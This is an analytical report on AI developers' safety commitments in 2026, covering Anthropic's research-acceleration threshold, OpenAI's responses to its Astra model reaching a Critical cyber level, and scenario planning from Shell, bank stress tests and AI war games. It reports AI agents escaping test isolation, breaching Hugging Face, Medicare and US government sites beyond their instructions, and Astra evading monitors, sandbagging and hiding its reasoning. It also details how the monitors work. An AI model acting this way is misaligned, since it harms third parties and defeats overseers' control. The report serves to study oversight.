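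Better algorithms require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

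If that is roughly right, Anthropic now gets about as much effective research labour in 30 days as it would in ten months without AI. Its 30-day deadline for an extra risk analysis could then leave room for much more progress, and so for crossing another threshold, than the calendar suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

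### November 2026: meeting a threshold in advance

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for its planned stock market listing. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

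Anthropic's safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report's judgment is about a single model, while the other statement is about the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November.

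Acting on expectations makes sense when benchmarks only measure research that has already happened. It gives the company the time it would need to prepare for several uncertainties resolving at once. But forecasts are harder to check than test results, and Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR also lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share.

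The finding had limited consequences under version 3.4:

| Measure | Does the finding require it? |
|---|---|
| Ambitious research projects on security | Yes |
| Records of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for threats | Yes |
| Systematic alignment tests and better searches for jailbreaks | Yes |
| Risk Reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer | Yes |
| Security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers | No, this is a recommendation to the industry |
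| A pause or delay | Not by itself |

These plans are substantial, but most weren't new. Anthropic had already listed similar goals in its Roadmap in February, and the policy sets no deadline for completing them. On 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

The finding alone would not oblige Anthropic to delay. It isn't clear whether a forecast about the overall pace of research would meet the condition that Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. Even if it did, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had a clear lead or all its close rivals were being careful, and neither seems likely. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings consistent with what OpenAI has been reporting about its own research.

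### Would the old policy have done better?

Anthropic's policy before February 2026 had a threshold for dramatically accelerating AI progress. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic already measured it by whether a model could compress two years of progress into one. Reaching the threshold would have called for security against theft by states. Without that security, the company would have had to pause or invoke the policy's exception for cases where rivals were careless.

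The old threshold might not have applied in November. It concerned what a model could do, and Anthropic didn't think Mythos 5.2 had crossed even the newer version. But if it had applied, the company would have had to choose publicly between stopping and explaining why its rivals justified continuing.

Such a choice would have been more definite than anything in version 3.4. The pause would have been feasible, though very expensive, even if the security was not feasible. Whether it would have made anyone safer depends on how rivals responded, and we can't determine that from Anthropic's argument without evidence about them.

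Version 3.4 clearly specifies what Anthropic should prepare, but not whether it should continue. The preparations are feasible, and better monitoring should make sabotage by an AI system easier to catch. The preparations may protect much less against theft by a well-resourced state, because the policy requires Anthropic to research stronger security but not to achieve it before continuing.

Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by February 2027. If it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important evidence, Anthropic must give the missing material to an outside reviewer and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer can criticise a decision to continue, but can't overturn it.

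## What happened at OpenAI when a capability threshold and a security incident coincided?

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice between July and October 2026, both times in response to an incident rather than a capability threshold. Between the two halts, it also had to apply its if-then commitment. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which a model could break into well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI held back some of its work on Astra and strengthened its safeguards. It judged them sufficient on 1 September and released the model two days later.

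### Two breaches before the threshold

In June, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

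A better-known incident became public in July. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes it in outline. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, the models got past the controls that isolated them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

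OpenAI had a good reason to reduce the safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, it tests a version of each model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. A model that refused every hacking task would look harmless even if it could do them. But removing the refusals also makes the most informative tests the most dangerous to run, and here an attempt to measure capability led directly to a security incident.

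OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it uses for customers would have prevented the breach. That should reassure customers, but it is less reassuring about internal testing, because OpenAI has to lower those safeguards again for the next test.

In response, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates this pause to July, so it seems to have begun before the company knew that Astra might be Critical.

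No capability threshold had given warning of the breach, which did not involve Astra. Before July, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were frontier training runs and its employees' own use of models. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

### August: Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, and published it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company responded by tightening security around Astra and pausing any work on the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, and promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations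 test the model.

The two developments overlapped because OpenAI was still working through the activities it had stopped after the Hugging Face breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also acknowledged breaching outside systems during tests, and that Meta had disclosed a similar intrusion on 5 August. Lawmakers in Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

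Three developers reported intrusions within a few weeks of one another, probably because several companies' models had become good enough at hacking, and independent enough, to do damage when a test environment had a flaw.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards. It also reported that "a significant number" of Astra activities remained on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments. Safety and alignment research would move first and so resume first, a rule that OpenAI's framework had not supplied.

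The company also described a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each token, a word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. Two time limits apply after that:

- OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up concerning activity.
- If the system thinks a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

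Up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause without breaking either limit. That is quick for a company, but it may be slow for an agent, which can do a great deal in that time. The second limit rightly requires the activity to stop if the staff are unsure.

Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it watches, though this varies widely between tasks. The estimate doesn't include delays to research.

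### September: a Critical rating and a release

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. Four days later it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical.

The evidence was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody knew about. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke into a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

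In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It cited improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked the surrounding security systems when given very hard or impossible tasks | 56% | 0% |

The second test was a response to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach, along with tempting targets, to see whether they would attack the targets instead of doing the tasks. The improvement is large, but the result shows only that Astra behaved well in one simulated setting. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model will be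 reliable elsewhere.

The refusal figure also means that about one in twelve of these requests still succeeded against the model itself. OpenAI relies on further layers to catch them, including classifiers and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber features. At first, only a small group of testers could use those features.

Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it had more control over what its written reasoning revealed and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI had seen this behaviour mainly when it asked for it, and Astra broke fewer safety rules overall. But the company had made monitoring one of its three main safeguards in August, and by early September it had evidence that this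 safeguard was weakening.

### A second pause and a delayed model

On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service on the internet, although OpenAI had meant it to work from a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and done more security testing.

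In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones but decided not to restart the run, because the model had broken out even though its training already penalised that behaviour.

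OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon reports that the incidents didn't appear to have exposed any nonpublic information. In one case, agents had collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to.

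Three days later OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also covers safeguards the company introduced afterwards.

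### Rivals and the White House

On 14 August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic published a 186-page report in which it argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In June, Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want everyone to stop without thinking that it should stop alone. But they left OpenAI slowing down while a close competitor did not, as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

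OpenAI has a competitor clause that can permit weaker safeguards. The clause could have mattered here, but the company didn't invoke it in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September, and instead looked for a way to slow its rivals.

In the second week of September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company might be able to coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other developers, but acknowledged that competitors might refuse (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, citing a Bloomberg account of the meeting). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also supported voluntary pauses until the industry had shared safety benchmarks.

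Coordination would address Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, because no developer would fall behind if all slowed down equally. But each would need to trust that the others had slowed down.

Rivals moved partway towards this. By mid-August, the frontier companies had already signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", although Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. By late September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for a moderate slowdown, and Altman supported him. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training. It did so after reviewing more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and finding three incidents.

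None of this amounted to an agreed slowdown. As late as 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI was proposing common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards worked. OpenAI wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it did not specify where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

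The American government's position was also unsettled. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the Astra delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The administration had briefed some companies that week on a process for evaluating models before release, but it hadn't yet explained how long reviews would take or who would see the models.

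In late September, Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". AI executives were due to meet Trump at the White House on 29 September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to attend. OpenAI went into the meeting with its most advanced training on hold and a model it had just delayed. Its chief executive wanted a slowdown, which Trump opposed.

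### Which actions did the trigger require?

Both events shaped OpenAI's safeguards for Astra, so their effects are hard to separate. But the system card distinguishes the controls OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach from those it added once it thought Astra might be Critical.

| Action | What prompted it | Did the Critical trigger require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Halting tool use in research clusters, July | Hugging Face breach | No |
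| Two-week training pause | Hugging Face breach | No |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of new controls, 7 August | Possible Critical rating | Yes, and perhaps more |
| Monitoring all tool use by Astra | Possible Critical rating | It required adequate safeguards, but OpenAI chose this one |
| Holding back the largest run until 28 August | Both | Partly |
| Limiting access to Astra's cyber features | Critical rating | It required adequate safeguards, but OpenAI chose this one |
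| Second pause, September | Agent reaching the internet | No |
| Delaying GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Unclear |
| Proposing a coordinated slowdown | Several companies' incidents and the race between them | No |

The "perhaps more" in the third row matters most. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls and continued the rest.

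The better defence of OpenAI is that it specified a standard on 7 August and stopped whatever fell below it. A stricter reader could answer that the standard was unfinished, since OpenAI added requirements throughout August, and that all development of Astra should have stopped in the meantime. A weaker defence is that the halt didn't apply yet, because on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level. But the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, so waiting for certainty would go against its purpose.

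OpenAI improvised much of its response during the event. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. In 2025 OpenAI had also decided to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous testing by its own simulated attackers. Drills might have shown earlier that it had no written plan for deciding which research to restart first.

The GPT-6.1 delay is "unclear" because an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI was applying the framework or its managers made a separate, cautious decision. The framework forbids OpenAI to release a model whose safeguards are insufficient, and those safeguards include protection against misbehaviour by the model itself. But Jain referred to a general "bar" for safety and alignment, not to a specific rule.

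### Did the commitment work?

The case for OpenAI is that the trigger worked as intended. The company acted on uncertainty instead of waiting for proof, told the public within a day, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

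The case against OpenAI's response is that its rules for Critical models were unfinished when it needed them, and that it then judged its own work. The company wrote the standard, built the safeguards, ran most of the published tests and decided the result was good enough to sell. All this happened in the 27 days between the first warning and the release.

The framework's internal checks are weak. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. No outside body has to approve it, although OpenAI planned to have outsiders test the model.

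OpenAI had faced doubts about its self-assessment before. In February, a watchdog group accused it of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly California's new AI law, when it released a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI disputed the claim. The accusation helps explain why some people would want more than the company's own assessment of Astra, though it doesn't show that the assessment was wrong.

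Each side has a point about a different stage. The trigger worked well as an alarm. It made a possible danger public before anyone had settled how serious it was, and it gave employees who wanted to slow down a written rule to cite. It worked less well as a standard for restarting, because outsiders couldn't tell from the framework what evidence would justify restarting the large run on 28 August. They learned about the restart and the Critical rating only four days later.

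The trigger also should not get credit for both pauses, since OpenAI would probably have paused in July even without Astra. If the Hugging Face breach had not happened, OpenAI might have had to build its isolation and monitoring for Astra from a much weaker starting point. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, gave another reason for OpenAI's caution, which was that more researchers would have left without a pause. Freedman also expected the length and quality of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

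### Was the response definite, feasible and protective?

OpenAI had not clearly specified most of its response in advance. On 7 August, two informed readers of the framework could have agreed that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards but disagreed about whether it had to stop all work on Astra. The framework gave even less guidance on the September pause. The 30-minute rule is much closer to a definite commitment because it specifies who must act, when, and what happens if they are unsure. But it covers individual runs, not decisions to release a model or restart a training programme.

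OpenAI stopped its most advanced training, fixed problems and resumed, while ChatGPT stayed available to the public. This is useful evidence that a leading developer can pause training. However, the September pause ended within 11 days of the incident that prompted it, so it doesn't show that a company could keep one up for months while rivals carried on.

There were also signs of strain on shared resources, both staff and computing power. By mid-August several senior safety staff, including the head of safety systems, had recently left, just as the company needed their expertise. In September OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep serving existing ones. The company attributed the shortage to demand for Astra, not to monitoring, but it had also chosen to monitor every use of tools by Astra's customers, which uses the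 same computing power.

It is harder to judge whether the response was protective. In this case, stronger isolation and monitoring addressed both the Hugging Face breach and the danger from Astra, so the two events required many of the same repairs. The September incident suggests that the monitoring was worthwhile, since reviewers heard about the problem in less than 20 minutes. It also shows that an agent could still get out after weeks of work on containment. OpenAI did at least pause training as well as evaluation. If it had paused only evaluation, its models could have crossed another threshold before anyone checked.

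The incidents that came to light in September weaken the case further. When OpenAI explained its new approach in August, it cited the Hugging Face breach and Astra but not the Medicare breach in June. It disclosed the incidents on US government websites only after releasing Astra. Either OpenAI didn't yet know about all of these incidents and judged its safeguards on an incomplete record, or it did know and outsiders had to assess that judgement without the full record.

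## How does scenario planning treat factors that change together?

Scenario planning combines several changes in one story so planners can work out how they would affect each other before any of them happens. OpenAI did some of this work under pressure in August 2026, when it had to decide which Astra projects to restart first. A company that uses scenario planning describes a few internally consistent futures in advance and checks how its current plan would fare in each.

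The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the forces that could change the organisation's situation, such as technology, competitors and law.
2. Separate what is already certain from what is still open.
3. Build a few futures in which the open questions resolve in combinations that make sense together.
4. Test the present plan in each future.
5. Choose early signs that would show which future is arriving.

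Pierre Wack, who directed this work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell from 1971 to 1981, illustrated the second step with the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper part of the river, he wrote in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. Once the rain has fallen, the only open questions are about its consequences.

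### Shell before the oil shock

Wack's first attempt, for Shell's French company, combined two uncertainties. Natural gas could be plentiful or scarce, and France could keep or loosen the rules that favoured its national oil companies. The four resulting futures suggested only simplistic and conflicting strategies. A table of the 16 possible outcomes of four yes-or-no events would have much the same defect, because it wouldn't explain how any outcome would come about.

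The team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. It expected Iran's reserves to start shrinking in the second half of the 1970s, which would give Iran a reason to raise prices instead of output. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. No exporter had both large reserves and a strong need for the income from pumping them. Wack concluded that a shortage was coming whatever else happened, but that its timing, its size and the response to it were uncertain.

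In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios to Shell's top managers. In the first, a disruption arrived in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement. The scenarios in this family differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the problem.

In the second family of scenarios, the world found enough oil. One became known as "three miracles" because it needed three very unlikely things at once. Explorers would have to make huge discoveries in every oil region, producing countries would have to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and there could be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance of yielding enough, but thought it very unlikely that all would. If the regions were independent, for example, the chance of three all succeeding would be 0.3<sup>3</sup>,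 or 2.7 percent. Managers who expected business as usual were therefore relying on several unlikely, favorable events happening together.

By 1973 the team could drop some scenarios. One depended on about ten years of low growth, but the world economy was booming. The team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for it too early.

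Nobody knew when the shock would come, so the team simulated it before, during and after an ordinary economic downturn. These simulations led Shell to prepare for a much worse decline than it might otherwise have expected. They are also the part of Shell's work closest to the problem of joint events, because they varied the order of the same two events.

### How much did the scenarios help Shell?

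The oil embargo came in October 1973, and prices quadrupled. Shell had anticipated this kind of shock but not its date or full size. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, recalls that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, had privately guessed $10 to $12. A Shell report in May 1973 warned of a threat to the industrial economies, though its writers called this "an extreme assumption".

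Scenarios could also encourage bad investments. In one from 1971, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the energy market, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a company with a new type of nuclear reactor. Shell later concluded that it couldn't build the reactor profitably, and its partner bought out its share in 1981.

Historians disagree about how much the method changed what Shell did. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls a direct link to better strategy or financial success "questionable" and argues that business publishers later built up Wack's reputation. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, accepts much of this but concludes from Wack's papers that his forecasts did influence the company. British government archives also suggest that the scenario method shaped ministers' response to the crisis. Turnbull argues that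 Shell used the scenarios partly to discourage governments from nationalising oil or interfering in its business.

Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 presentations in the months that followed. So he stopped trying to produce a good document and began trying to change how managers saw their business.

### Bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses a stricter version of the method. Each year it gives large banks a hypothetical recession and estimates their losses. Every bank faces the same scenario, and the regulator specifies it in numbers. In the "severely adverse" scenario for 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) combined these shocks:

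| Measure | Change in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises 5.5 percentage points to 10% |
| Economic output | Falls 4.6% from peak to trough |
| House prices | Fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Fall 39% |
| Share prices | Fall 58% |
| Interest rate on three-month government debt | Falls 3.6 points to 0.1% |
| Interest rate on ten-year government debt | Falls 1.8 points to 2.3% |
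| Extra interest that medium-grade companies pay to borrow | Rises 4.7 points to 5.7% |

The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* attributes all of this to a single cause, an abrupt fall in investors' appetite for risk.

A mortgage shows why the shocks have to be tested together. Suppose a bank has lent $80,000 against a house worth $100,000. If the borrower loses a job and stops paying while house prices hold steady, the bank can sell the house and recover its money. If house prices fall by 30 percent but the borrower keeps paying, the bank again loses nothing. If both happen, the house sells for $70,000 and the bank loses $10,000, a loss that testing each shock separately would have missed.

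An ordinary stress test starts with the shocks and works forward to the damage. In a reverse stress test, which British regulators began requiring after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank starts with its own failure and works back to the combinations that would cause it. Suppose the bank in this example has many identical mortgages and $4,000 of capital for each one. Its average loss per mortgage is the share of borrowers who default, multiplied by whatever part of the fall in price exceeds $20,000. These combinations would use up its capital:

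| Fall in house prices | Share of borrowers who default |
|---|---|
| 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 10% |

If the bank ran only an ordinary test, with house prices falling 30 percent and 20 percent of borrowers defaulting, it would lose half its capital and pass. Working backwards from failure, it would find that the same number of defaults would ruin it if house prices fell 40 percent.

### Four events in one month

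A frontier developer could test its safety framework the same way. Suppose a published research advance makes every leading company's models much better at hacking. One developer is using its newest model internally but hasn't released it. The advance has made the model more tempting to steal, helped a rival build something similar, and alarmed the government.

| Date | Event | What the rule for that event requires | What the earlier events change |
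|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Tests show that the model can break into well-defended systems | Restrict it to a few testers | Nothing yet |
| 8 March | Security staff discover that thieves copied the weights on 22 February | Investigate and repair the breach | The company needs the restricted model to find the software flaws that the thieves could exploit |
| 15 March | A rival releases a comparable model with weak safeguards | Decide whether the competitor clause applies | If an attack follows, investigators may be unable to tell whether the attackers used the stolen copy or the rival's product |
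| 22 March | The government orders developers to stop running such models until officials inspect them | Comply | The order stops the search for flaws |

On 8 March, as an emergency measure, the company could use its model to search widely used programs for flaws and give the software's makers time to repair them. But the rule that took effect a week earlier bars the engineers who would run the search from using the model. Executives take three days to agree on an exception. From 11 March, the engineers check ten programs a day from a list of 300.

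By the time the order arrives, they have checked 110. The thieves have had their copy for four weeks and will not obey the order. Nobody at the company has broken a rule, and the officials had a sensible reason to want an inspection. But the theft and the order together mean that the people trying to limit the damage have to stop, while the thieves, who might cause it, can continue.

With only a list of thresholds, the company would have known to strengthen its safeguards on 1 March, but not that a safeguard and an emergency measure both depended on access to the same model, or that the officials drafting the order needed to know about the search. It could also have missed both problems if it had written a separate scenario for each risk, as the EU's Code of Practice allows.

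Changing the sequence of events, as Shell did, reveals a different problem. If the government's order came on 28 February, the company would have to stop testing before it finished. On 8 March it would learn that thieves had a model whose abilities it had never established and could no longer legally test, so its warning to potential victims would have to be much vaguer.

The company could also work backwards from a disaster. Suppose attackers shut down a hospital network through a flaw that the developer's model could have found. This could happen only if the attackers had a capable model and the software's maker hadn't repaired the flaw in time. Before 15 March, preventing the theft might have been enough to deny them the model. After that date they could use the rival's, so better security at one company would no longer prevent the attack. A quick warning to the software's maker could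 still help, whichever model the attackers used.

### Why a detailed story can mislead

A vivid month like this one can seem much likelier than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with a description of Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. About 85 percent of the students they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

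Experts make the same mistake about the future. Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although adding the invasion made the scenario less probable. The invasion made the scenario more convincing because it supplied a reason for the break.

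In the earlier illustration with a common cause, all four events had a 1.9 percent chance of happening in the same quarter. If their 24 possible orders were equally likely, the order in the March scenario would have about a 0.08 percent chance. Requiring specific dates would lower that further. A developer that bought equipment useful only in that exact sequence would probably waste its money.

Wack's planners had a partial answer to this problem. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that Shell wanted its scenarios to be plausible and avoided assigning them probabilities. Shell also found that when it offered three scenarios, managers tended to choose the middle one as their best guess, so from 1989 it normally offered two. Neither practice removes the fallacy, because people overrate plausible stories. The "three miracles" scenario worked better because it broke an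 attractive story into the separate conditions that all had to come true.

Evidence that scenario planning improves results is limited. Wilkinson and Kupers cite René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, who surveyed 77 large companies and found that formal "strategic foresight" helped them notice change, respond to it, influence others and learn. But foresight covers more than scenario planning, and a survey can't easily show whether it made companies better or whether well-run companies do more of it. Wilkinson is a former member of Shell's scenario team and Kupers a former Shell executive, yet they report that Shell came close to closing its scenario operation at least three times and that top managers largely ignored the team's work in the 1980s.

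In *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, a case study of Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016, Vecchiato (2019) found that the company's scenarios had missed some major developments. This is a smaller failure for scenario planning than it would be for forecasting, but a company that has prepared for two possible futures can still face one it didn't consider.

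### Games about AI races

Written scenarios are also limited because their author decides what everyone does. In a simulation game, other people make those decisions and can surprise the planner. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build powerful AI, usually has four teams playing governments and technology companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours. Its creators tried to shorten it, but one of them, Ross Gruetzemacher, told Axios that this "just doesn't work".

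*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to sustain them, and unexpected crises could change the whole course of a game. These findings come from the people who ran the games, not from a comparison with groups that didn't play. They show what players tend to do under the designers' rules, and governments and companies may act differently.

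RAND runs shorter exercises in which participants advise the US president during an AI crisis. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND has since run many more.

One of these scenarios combines three of the four kinds of change. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran it six times. Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

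The players had to judge technical claims about both programmes, and their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This suggests that a developer could receive an order like the one on 22 March quickly and without the consultation that might have saved the search for flaws.

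Two other reports in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series describe exercises about harm that has already begun. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In both sets, the players mainly had to decide what the government should do, so the exercises provide less evidence about whether a company could carry out its own safety framework.

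AI companies seem to have published very little about their own drills. OpenAI's 2023 framework recommended safety drills at least once a year, but the company gave them lower priority in 2025. RAND reports in *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* that industry leaders have taken part in its simulations. That experience is useful, but it doesn't test whether a particular company's staff can find the right person at night or withdraw a model within an hour.

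Outsiders have started to reconstruct real incidents instead. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) uses an exercise based on the Hugging Face breach, with seven roles that include the developer, a regulator, rival developers and investigators. It finds that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted, which is a problem for both investigators and sceptics. However, the players in these runs followed fixed scripts because the researchers were testing AI systems as judges of the game, so the runs can't show how real executives would respond.

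### Scenarios don't bind anyone

Scenario planning's main weakness is that a company can learn from an exercise and then do nothing. Two-thirds of Shell's decision centres were free to carry on as before. An if-then commitment at least requires a response, even if it handles combinations of factors badly.

Bank stress tests show how a regulator can connect a scenario to an obligation. Under its capital rule, the Federal Reserve (2026) sets how much capital large banks must hold as a cushion against losses, based partly on how they would fare in an imagined recession. A bank that would lose more in that recession can therefore face a stricter requirement before any real recession begins.

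A regulator can also use a stress test to inform itself and investors without letting the results change capital requirements. In June 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimum capital requirement in the test, but that the results would not change how much capital they had to hold. It kept the existing requirements until 2027, when it plans to use loss models that take public comments into account.

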